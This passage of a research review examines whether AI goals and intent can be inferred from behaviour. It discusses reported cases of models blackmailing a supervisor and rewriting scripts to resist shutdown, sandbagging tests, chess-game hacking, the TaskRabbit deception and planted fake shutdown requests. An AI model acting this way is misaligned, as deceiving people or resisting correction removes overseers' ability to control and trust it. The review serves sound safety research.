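We can instead test the assumptions where we already know the goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from behaviour on tasks with known rewards. A suitable model of choice can also help separate goals from beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, but they made different choices because they had different beliefs about how it could get there. The paper's method recovered the same reward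 function from both sets of choices.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applied a related approach to three language models in games where a model's own payoff could conflict with the other player's payoff, equality or an environmental benefit. The researchers instructed the models to follow 24 profiles of priorities, such as caring only about their own payoff. A small contribution to a shared pot could mean that a model cared little about the other player or that it failed to plan ahead. The researchers therefore estimated how much weight a model gave each outcome together with several departures from ideal planning, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the last move or choosing at random.

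Estimates from one game helped somewhat to predict play in the others, which is reasonable evidence that they captured something stable about how the models choose. Preferences estimated from standard economic choice tasks did not consistently predict play in the games.

But the estimates depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the choices. Abels and colleagues told each model what rule the other player would follow, then calculated the value of its actions as if the model believed what it was told. Their formula also assumes that a higher value never makes an action less likely, which excludes the minimiser.

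### How far can interventions narrow the candidates?

Amin and Singh show that a researcher who controls the environment completely can measure how much an agent values different situations with few experiments. The researcher first has the agent choose between pairs of situations, as in a knockout tournament, to find the ones it values most and least. The researcher then offers the agent a choice between each remaining situation for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. Those odds show where the situation lies on the scale from worst to best. Because one experiment can test many situations at once, about 30 experiments would be enough to place 1,024 situations to within a thousandth of the full range.

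Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a similar result for agents whose choices are random in a particular way. An observer can work out such an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

Both results assume that we know how the agent plans. Amin and Singh assume that it always acts optimally. An agent with the opposite values that always chose the worst action by those values would make the same choices in every experiment, and the procedure would return the opposite of its actual values. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann hold that observing an agent in more environments won't necessarily resolve the problem.

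In practice, we can dismiss the minimiser by making the small assumption that a system which developers trained to succeed at tasks does not systematically act against what it values. Interventions can also help test explanations based on fixed rules. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has more likely learned a habit than formed a plan to mislead. If it changed tactics instead, a defender of the habit explanation could add a second habit to cover the new behaviour, but only after seeing the result, whereas someone who attributed a plan could have predicted it. Successful predictions of this kind are a good reason to take a goal attribution seriously.

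More seriously, experiments only test the conditions that researchers think to vary. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse running towards cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. Adding a condition to a goal gives a different goal, and both fit the behaviour until someone tests a case where the condition fails. For example, a coding agent's behaviour may fit both the goal of making a project work and the goal of making it look complete, until the agent can achieve one without the other.

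Language models also fall well short of the agents in the theorems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists what researchers would need to identify a goal from behaviour: full observability, an agent that maximises utility, perfect generalisation to new environments, and the freedom to design those environments. It concludes that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

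### Prediction without knowing the goal

None of these theorems shows that AI systems lack goals. They also apply to people, and nobody concludes from them that people have no goals. We may still have good reasons from outside the behavioural data to find one explanation more believable than the others.

Two explanations that produce the same policy predict the same actions in every situation the policy covers, so someone who only needs to predict what a system will do in those situations doesn't have to choose between them. An engineer who has tested an agent on thousands of representative tasks can reasonably predict how it will handle the next one without knowing whether the agent values finishing it.

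Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. The mistake might show only when his options change, for instance if a doctor offers him a treatment that removes the craving.

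## What else can produce behaviour that looks strategic?

A few ordinary explanations account for most of the difficulty in interpreting behaviour that looks strategic, so researchers don't have to rule out every explanation that fits in principle. An agent that seems to be scheming may have followed an ambiguous instruction, played a character that the scenario suggested, carried on with a task because its training rewarded finishing tasks, made a mistake, or responded to the researchers' own hints. Researchers can test each explanation by changing the relevant part of the experiment and checking whether the behaviour changes.

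### Washoe, Koko and Nim

Summerfield and colleagues compare today's research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who could use 132 signs within a few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a phrase she had put together herself, but she could also have been naming the water and then the bird.

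The people who judged the apes' signing were often very attached to them. The Gardners raised Washoe like their own child, and Francine Patterson, who taught over 1,000 signs to a gorilla called Koko, called herself Koko's "mother". Researchers recorded the most impressive combinations of signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was at first just as hopeful about his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He changed his mind after he recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and saw in the videos that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Similarly, in the early 20th century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing.

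Terrace also asked what a chimpanzee with no grasp of syntax would do. It might just keep signing for things it wanted until it got them, and Nim's signing looked a lot like that. One string of 16 signs began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange" and continued in the same way. After Terrace published his analysis, funders withdrew from the field.

Researchers who study AI agents can run the same scenario a thousand times with one sentence changed, which Terrace could not do with Nim.

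### Mistakes, instructions and hints

Summerfield and colleagues complain that scheming research often doesn't use this advantage. They say the research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. They ask for better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

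In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-job site, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), and posed as a blind person. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. The prompts aren't public, so we don't know whether anyone hinted at the lie as well.

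In another study, models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, and sometimes hacked the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 did this, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse the engine. Bad players often make unexpected moves, so this definition would count plain errors as cheating.

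In some experiments, researchers instruct the model to behave in the way they are studying. "Sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming on a test. In the paper that introduced the term, researchers used the system prompt to tell a model to give wrong answers where correct ones might reveal dangerous information, and the model did. This shows that the model can underperform on request, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out the mundane explanation that models tend to follow instructions.

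A model can also be following an instruction that the experimenters didn't realise they had given. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh describe a test where a model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 often scored below that, which looked like an attempt to get deployed. But the prompt also said "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", and in its chain of thought R1 often quoted this sentence and concluded that the user wanted a low score. When Kroiz and Singh clarified what the user wanted, R1's sandbagging rate fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero.

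They conclude that confusion explained the sandbagging, but their changes to the prompt did more than clarify it. One version labelled the passage about deployment as information for developers that models should ignore. The model may have stopped sandbagging because it now understood the user, or because it followed the label's instruction to disregard the consequences. In a companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues describe this as a general problem with their method, since it is hard to know what a change to the prompt actually changes.

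The best-known scheming result is harder to explain as confusion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues note that, by the experimenters' account, the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore shows that the model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in a less contrived setting.

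They also ask what we would conclude if researchers told a model to recommend one dessert, then informed it that another was better, and it wavered between the two. Many scheming tests have this structure, but with a more menacing story. Since then, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, found 698 scheming-related incidents in transcripts that users had posted online. This has weakened the criticism that scheming tests are contrived, though what caused those incidents is a separate question.

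### Playing a part

The blackmail scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, and language models have learned from many thrillers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue in whatever character the conversation has set up. Rogue AI systems that attack humans to protect themselves are familiar characters in science fiction, so a suitable prompt can get a model to play one.

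Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to illustrate how chatbots play characters. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes/no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think the model similarly keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation narrows them down.

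On the role-play account, a threatening email is evidence of what the character wants, but there may be nothing behind the character that wants anything. Shanahan and colleagues say that it is "role-play all the way down", but they were writing about base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers now train agents extensively to complete tasks, which could give them tendencies that persist across characters.

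Researchers can also stretch the role-play explanation to fit any behaviour after the fact. It is useful only if it makes predictions, for example that the blackmail will become rarer if researchers keep the incentives the same but make the story less dramatic.

Role-play does not make an agent safe either. If an agent with a real email account plays a blackmailer, a real person receives the threat. Shanahan and colleagues accept that, in such cases, the difference between an agent that acts for itself and one that only role-plays doing so starts to look "a little moot".

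### Shutdown resistance

Two groups have tested these rival explanations using nearly the same experiment, in which AI models can interfere with attempts to shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials by Palisade Research across thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown. The model could let this happen and leave the task unfinished, or interfere, for instance by rewriting the shutdown script.

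According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the prompt clarified that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

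Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt, although developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority. In the worst case, a model resisted 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and changed the instructions step by step. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition:

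| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

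Gemini complied immediately in 7% of DeepMind's runs, but it didn't necessarily sabotage the other 93%. DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save results or submit answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

The researchers had adjusted the wording for Gemini, so they also tested it on o3 and o4-mini. Both models complied in all 500 runs of each clarified condition. A participant in BlueDot's one-week project sprint then repeated the comparison on o4-mini using Palisade's code. The model bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none with DeepMind's.

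When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote in its chain of thought that it had to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One of the DeepMind researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

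Palisade's researchers reply that they never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and the title of their paper attributes it to incomplete tasks. They also note that some models still resisted shutdown under their strongest instruction, and that there are so many possible prompts that a search can always find one that removes a particular behaviour. In earlier experiments, they had warned models that they would "never run again" after the shutdown, and resistance increased in every model tested. They considered this prompt unrealistic, and a model playing the role of a threatened AI might respond to it the same way as one that wanted to survive.

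Both groups now attribute much of the behaviour to a drive to complete the task. They agree that the behaviour depends heavily on wording and that it is a real concern. A person who tells an agent to allow itself to be shut down would reasonably expect it to comply, but some models did not.

There is still disagreement about how reassuring the clarified prompts are. One reader of DeepMind's post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what safety researchers have long predicted. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would get in the way of that goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. On this view, the clear instruction merely outweighed that reason. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that resisting shutdown because of the current task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training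 has left in the model. The experiment gives evidence only of the former, which is much less worrying if developers can control it with a sentence in the prompt.

### Why the clarified prompt tells us more

The easiest way to see the value of DeepMind's change is with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each describes the overall result of a batch of runs.

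| Result | Strong survival drive | Task habit with unclear priorities | Weak preference for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model usually resists under the original prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The model always complies under the clarified prompt | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose we start out thinking that a strong survival drive and a task habit are equally likely. Under the original prompt, both make resistance highly probable, so the likelihood ratio is:

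0.9 / 0.9 = 1

Seeing the model resist therefore leaves us where we started, however many trials we run.

The clarified prompt is different because a strong survival drive should override it. If the model always complies, the ratio in favour of the task habit is:

0.9 / 0.1 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1, which means a probability of 90% if these are the only two possibilities.

But a weak preference for survival, one that gives way to clear instructions, predicts the same results as the task habit under both prompts, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. DeepMind's researchers accept that the results don't rule out a mild preference of this kind. Their test in which shutdown came after the task does little to distinguish the two explanations, because the model was still told to shut down. To detect a weak preference, researchers would need to let the model choose whether to shut down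 when it has no task left to finish and no instruction about shutdown.

### Verified shutdown requests

An agent that reads "stop now" in the middle of a task may also have reason to doubt who wrote it, because attackers sometimes plant instructions in the files and web pages that agents read (prompt injection). In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents a tool for checking whether a shutdown request carried the operator's signature. They inserted requests into recordings of agents at work and ran 63,000 tests across seven recent models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers.

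Non-compliance rates were mostly much higher without the tool. On the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in 23.0% of tests without it and in none with it. Doubt about the source probably explains part of the difference, but the version with the tool also named a trusted operator and added a reminder to each request.

Low resistance isn't always a good sign. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none, but it also ignored genuine requests on the command-line tasks more often than any other model tested.

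Some agents checked a request, received confirmation that it was genuine, and still didn't stop, so doubt can't explain their behaviour. This happened in about 0.9% of all tests on developer conversations. Some non-compliance in these tests was probably error, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing shutdown. In another 25.8%, the agent said that the task came first. After verifying one request, Kimi K3 postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted", which sounds a lot like the task habit. Biyani and colleagues warn that such statements don't establish the underlying motivation.

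### Varying many factors

Controls can mislead when researchers have first searched for a scenario that produces bad behaviour. Suppose they write a scenario in which humans threaten to replace a model, and the model does not misbehave. They adjust the wording until it does, then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. This is weak evidence that the model responds to threats, because the search picked out a version that happened to work, and almost any change to that version is likely to reduce the effect. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and calls it circular analysis.

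To reduce the problem, their team at the UK AI Security Institute tuned its scenarios on random combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. The team varied 12 factors across 11 scenarios and 23 models, collecting 628,653 samples. Six factors, such as a conflict with the humans' goals or a threat of replacement, were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and instructions to consult humans.

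The two groups of factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans', had the expected effect in 92% of cases with a clear effect. But it made little difference whether the bad behaviour would achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences, which is roughly what the role-play account predicts. They add that their scenarios often described conflicts at length and mentioned effectiveness only subtly.

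UK AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, says the results support the view that earlier incidents were partly "genuine misalignment". The paper itself is rightly more cautious. In one scenario, goal conflict had a very large effect on recent Claude models, but in the transcripts they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email, a response that may have been reasonable.

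*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used duller scenarios to make role-play less likely. Each of its seven office-style tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget. Across 1,680 runs, ten models took the shortcut 5.1% of the time, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. These results are better explained by a habit of finishing tasks than by role-play.

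When a behaviour has several causes, one can also hide the effect of another. Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding email and let it discover that the main client used the company's product to monitor a population in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to investors in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference at first, but it did after the researchers removed several other reasons for disclosure. If they had stopped after the first comparison, they would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter.

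### Three levels of evidence

How much control an experiment needs depends on what its authors want to claim. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, distinguish three levels:

| Level | Claim it licenses | What researchers need to show | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | In this setting, under this scoring method, the behaviour occurs at this rate | Outputs that match a stated definition | Monitoring, further investigation, disclosure |
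| Functional | In a plausible deployment, the behaviour reliably causes a safety-relevant effect | The same effect across different prompts, users and settings | A stronger case for restrictions or regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | A particular factor causes the behaviour | Interventions, and tests of other explanations | Safety arguments that must hold under new conditions |

A study can give causal-mechanistic evidence for a narrow claim without showing any harm. Gupta and colleagues count a prompt condition as a possible cause, alongside training signals and internal mechanisms. DeepMind's comparison therefore gives causal evidence that unclear priorities produced the resistance in its environment, though it doesn't identify the process inside the model. Palisade's rates are behavioural evidence. Neither experiment gives functional evidence, because no harm followed when a model went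 on solving maths problems.

Even a behavioural claim can be unreliable when another language model does the scoring. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of outputs from a study of emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. The measured misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which judge model they used and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted.

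Researchers trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge classed 5.88% of its coherent responses as misaligned. Without a control like this, a researcher might blame harmful training examples for an effect that harmless but unusual data can also produce. Palisade's shutdown experiment largely avoids the problem of scoring responses, because its software checks for a file that appears only when a model has bypassed the shutdown.

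A serious objection to requiring this kind of rigour is that it may be wise to act on weak evidence if missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after their harms were apparent.

Gupta and colleagues answer that people can act on uncertain evidence without describing it as settled. Overclaiming diverts limited safety resources and damages researchers' credibility. Behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A company that finds its agent ignoring 2% of genuine stop requests should not wait to learn why before adding a shutdown mechanism that the agent can't access. But the cause matters when fixing the agent itself, since clearer instructions would help a confused agent but might not change one that was hiding a goal.

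## Can tests or formal definitions measure goal pursuit and intent?

Controls test one explanation of one behaviour at a time. Several groups have tried more general methods. Some score a system's goal-directedness, the degree to which its behaviour is organised around reaching some outcome, and others define which outcomes a system intends.

### Comparing results with abilities

To separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, test its skills one at a time. They then calculate how well the model would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully, and compare this with how well it actually does:

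score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

A model scores 1 if it uses its full capabilities, even if they are weak, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. It could measure each block as often as it liked, and it was told that the measurements were noisy and that repeating them would help. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. Everitt and colleagues used the errors from this test to simulate a builder that made the same errors but always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

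With four blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is:

(16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia interrupted it.

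Most of the eight models, all released by early 2025, fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its results remained well below what its skills allowed.

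The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues tested whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This is decent evidence of a disposition, though only in tasks involving blocks.

The score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Training may have given the model other aims, such as finishing quickly, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing those effectively. The method also assumes that models use their full ability on the small tests. If a model underperforms there too, the method will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high.

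A script that measured every block 20 times and stacked the two tallest would also score 1, so this test has the same weakness as the server experiment.

### Grid worlds of equal difficulty

Another approach combines behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They compared its moves with the shortest route. Then they reflected, rotated or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the difficulty of the problem. A model that just favoured moves to the right, for example, should have done better on some versions than on others. The researchers found no significant differences between the versions.

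Irrelevant objects did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves in that version took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a tendency learned in training was competing with the goal in the prompt.

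The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. The best probes identified the contents of each square with about 70% accuracy. They typically placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, so the model seems to have had an approximate map of the grid.

The map that the probes recovered helps with interpreting the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on that map. Some of these moves may therefore have been sensible choices based on a poor picture of the grid. Others may have matched the map by luck, since two of the four possible moves are often correct in an open grid. The model's moves also agreed somewhat more often with the real grid (87%) than with the recovered map (82.5%).

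Another set of probes predicted the model's next move with 66% accuracy once it had finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. But the researchers had less success when they tried to change the model's behaviour by editing its activations. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect, and the model's moves changed only when they edited all layers at once. So the model contains information about where the goal is, but it isn't clear that it uses the representation the probes found to choose its moves.

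### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask when it is worth describing a system as having a goal at all. A device description lists responses: for this input, produce that output. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. Each type of description makes the observed behaviour more or less probable. If we consider the two types equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

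P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues compared device and agent descriptions of a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to their last move and to whatever was directly in front of them, while the agents could aim for any of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the comparison favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the comparison favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. The agent description was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple device would have been unlikely to get there.

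These odds depend on which descriptions the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds strongly favour the agent description if the observer allows for agents that switch goals, and the device description if not, even though the triangle's movements are the same. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

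Allowing every possible description doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a device can be any computer program, and shorter programs are more likely. Then some device is a planning program with the agent's goal written into it, and it behaves just as the agent does. Its extra length makes it less likely at the start, but only by a fixed factor, so the odds in favour of an agent can't rise above a fixed limit however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which makes this kind of device less likely.

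An agent description can also be the best one for a system that doesn't plan. One part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, proposes moves from the current position without looking ahead. "It wants to win at Go" predicts those moves well and is much shorter than a list of the millions of numbers inside that part. Choosing a description this way is a probabilistic version of the intentional stance, and it is limited in the same way as evidence about the system's mechanisms.

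### Which outcomes does an agent intend?

Even a system that clearly pursues a goal does not intend everything it causes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intent in a way that separates aims from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason for acting were that outcome guaranteed to happen anyway.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

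The same test works on an agent that misstates its budget. Suppose a buyer agent can spend $60,000 but tells the seller that its limit is $50,000. The misstatement gets it a $10,000 discount and costs the salesperson a bonus. The agent values each dollar saved at 1 and subtracts 1,000 for the risk of being caught. If it said nothing about its budget, it would pay the full price.

| What we guarantee in advance | Value of saying nothing | Value of misstating the budget | Does the agent intend this outcome? |
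|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9,000 | |
| The discount | 10,000 | 9,000 | Yes, as its aim |
| The seller's belief that the limit is $50,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | Yes, as a means |
| The salesperson's loss of the bonus | 0 | 9,000 | No, it is a side effect |

Once the discount is certain, the agent does better by saying nothing, so the discount was its reason for misstating the budget. The seller's false belief passes the same test because it produces the discount. Guaranteeing that the salesperson loses the bonus gives the agent no reason to act differently.

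This definition corresponds to acting purposely under the Model Penal Code. An agent that was practically certain the salesperson would lose the bonus would be closer to acting knowingly, which Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out.

In the full definition, we compare the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂ that it could have followed. The agent intends the outcomes Y if:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when Y turns out as it would have under π

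Y must also be the smallest set of outcomes for which this holds. It has to be a set because people sometimes act for several reasons, none of them sufficient. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and she wouldn't give for only one of these benefits. She intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter, but she doesn't intend that, because if the three benefits were guaranteed anyway, she would have no reason to give, whether or not the newsletter was guaranteed too.

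Ward and colleagues' definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and corrects a problem in it. For example, a video app might show addictive clips to keep people watching. The best outcome for the app is that the user falls asleep with a video playing, but the app can't cause this. Under the older definition, an intended outcome has to be the best one possible, so the app intends the user to "watch" only when the user happens to fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead require that the agent's choice affect the outcome, at least as the agent understands the situation. Under their definition, the app intends the user to watch only when its clips cause the user to keep watching.

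We could fill in the table for the buyer only because we made up its values, its alternatives and its understanding of how the seller would react. A record of a real negotiation would contain the claim and the price but none of these details, which can change the answer. A buyer that had misread its instructions and thought $50,000 was its real limit would make the same claim and get the same discount, without intending to give the seller a false belief.

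### Testing the definition on real systems

Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version of their definition, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent maximises its expected utility under every possible intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. These strong assumptions exclude most of the rival explanations that make goals impossible to identify from behaviour alone. Without them, the test finds intentions almost everywhere. For example, a thermostat stops heating when the sun warms the room, so by this test it intended the room to be warm.

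The test works well on agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When researchers placed it in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent still went on to the end of the level, so the coin alone wasn't its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, which suggests it was pursuing the coin.

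Language models are harder to test because changing the prompt can change more than the outcome. When a user told GPT-4 they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, it told them to call an ambulance and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help.

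Ward and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user claimed to know how. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or the mention of C-4 may have made avoiding harm more important to it than being helpful.

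We could run a similar test on the buyer agents that invented budget limits in the licence negotiations, by telling them that the seller has already approved the discount. If they still invent limits, they probably weren't doing it to get the discount, and it is more likely that they were just talking the way corporate buyers talk. If they stop, we learn less, because a model that was only playing a buyer would also stop. Buyers in its training data rarely claim a tight budget after they have got their price.

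### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), who work at the Stanford centre that published *The Phantom Agent*, propose a much simpler measure in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives an AI system five scores from 0 to 4, based only on its behaviour, to decide how much human oversight it needs. This table shows invented scores for an agent like the one that built servers.

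| Dimension | What raters look for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeps to a stable goal despite distractions | 3 |
| Foresight | Anticipates the consequences of its actions | 2 |
| Volition | Starts subtasks that nobody asked for | 3 |
| Temporal commitment | Keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions | 3 |
| Coherence | Its steps and explanations fit together | 3 |

The overall score is the average:

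(3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 2.8

Level 0 covers scores below 1.0, and levels 1 to 4 start at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. This agent is at level 2. If another rater gave it 3 for foresight, its average would rise to 3.0, putting it at level 3, which calls for more oversight. A one-point difference between raters can therefore change the level, and nobody has yet measured how well raters agree.

Averaging also hides differences that matter for intent. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3. Yet a foresight score of 0 means the system does not anticipate consequences at all, and it is hard to see how it could intend any of them.

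Chiappetta and Mahari call the test "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". They apply it only to a hypothetical system that drafts contracts, which they place at about 3.0 without giving the five scores behind that figure. They describe the thresholds as provisional and warn that systems could learn to game the test. They also say the levels are a guide to oversight and don't show that a system is conscious or should count as a legal person. A company might sensibly use such a checklist to decide which agents need human approval for important actions, but a high score wouldn't show that the system had intended something.

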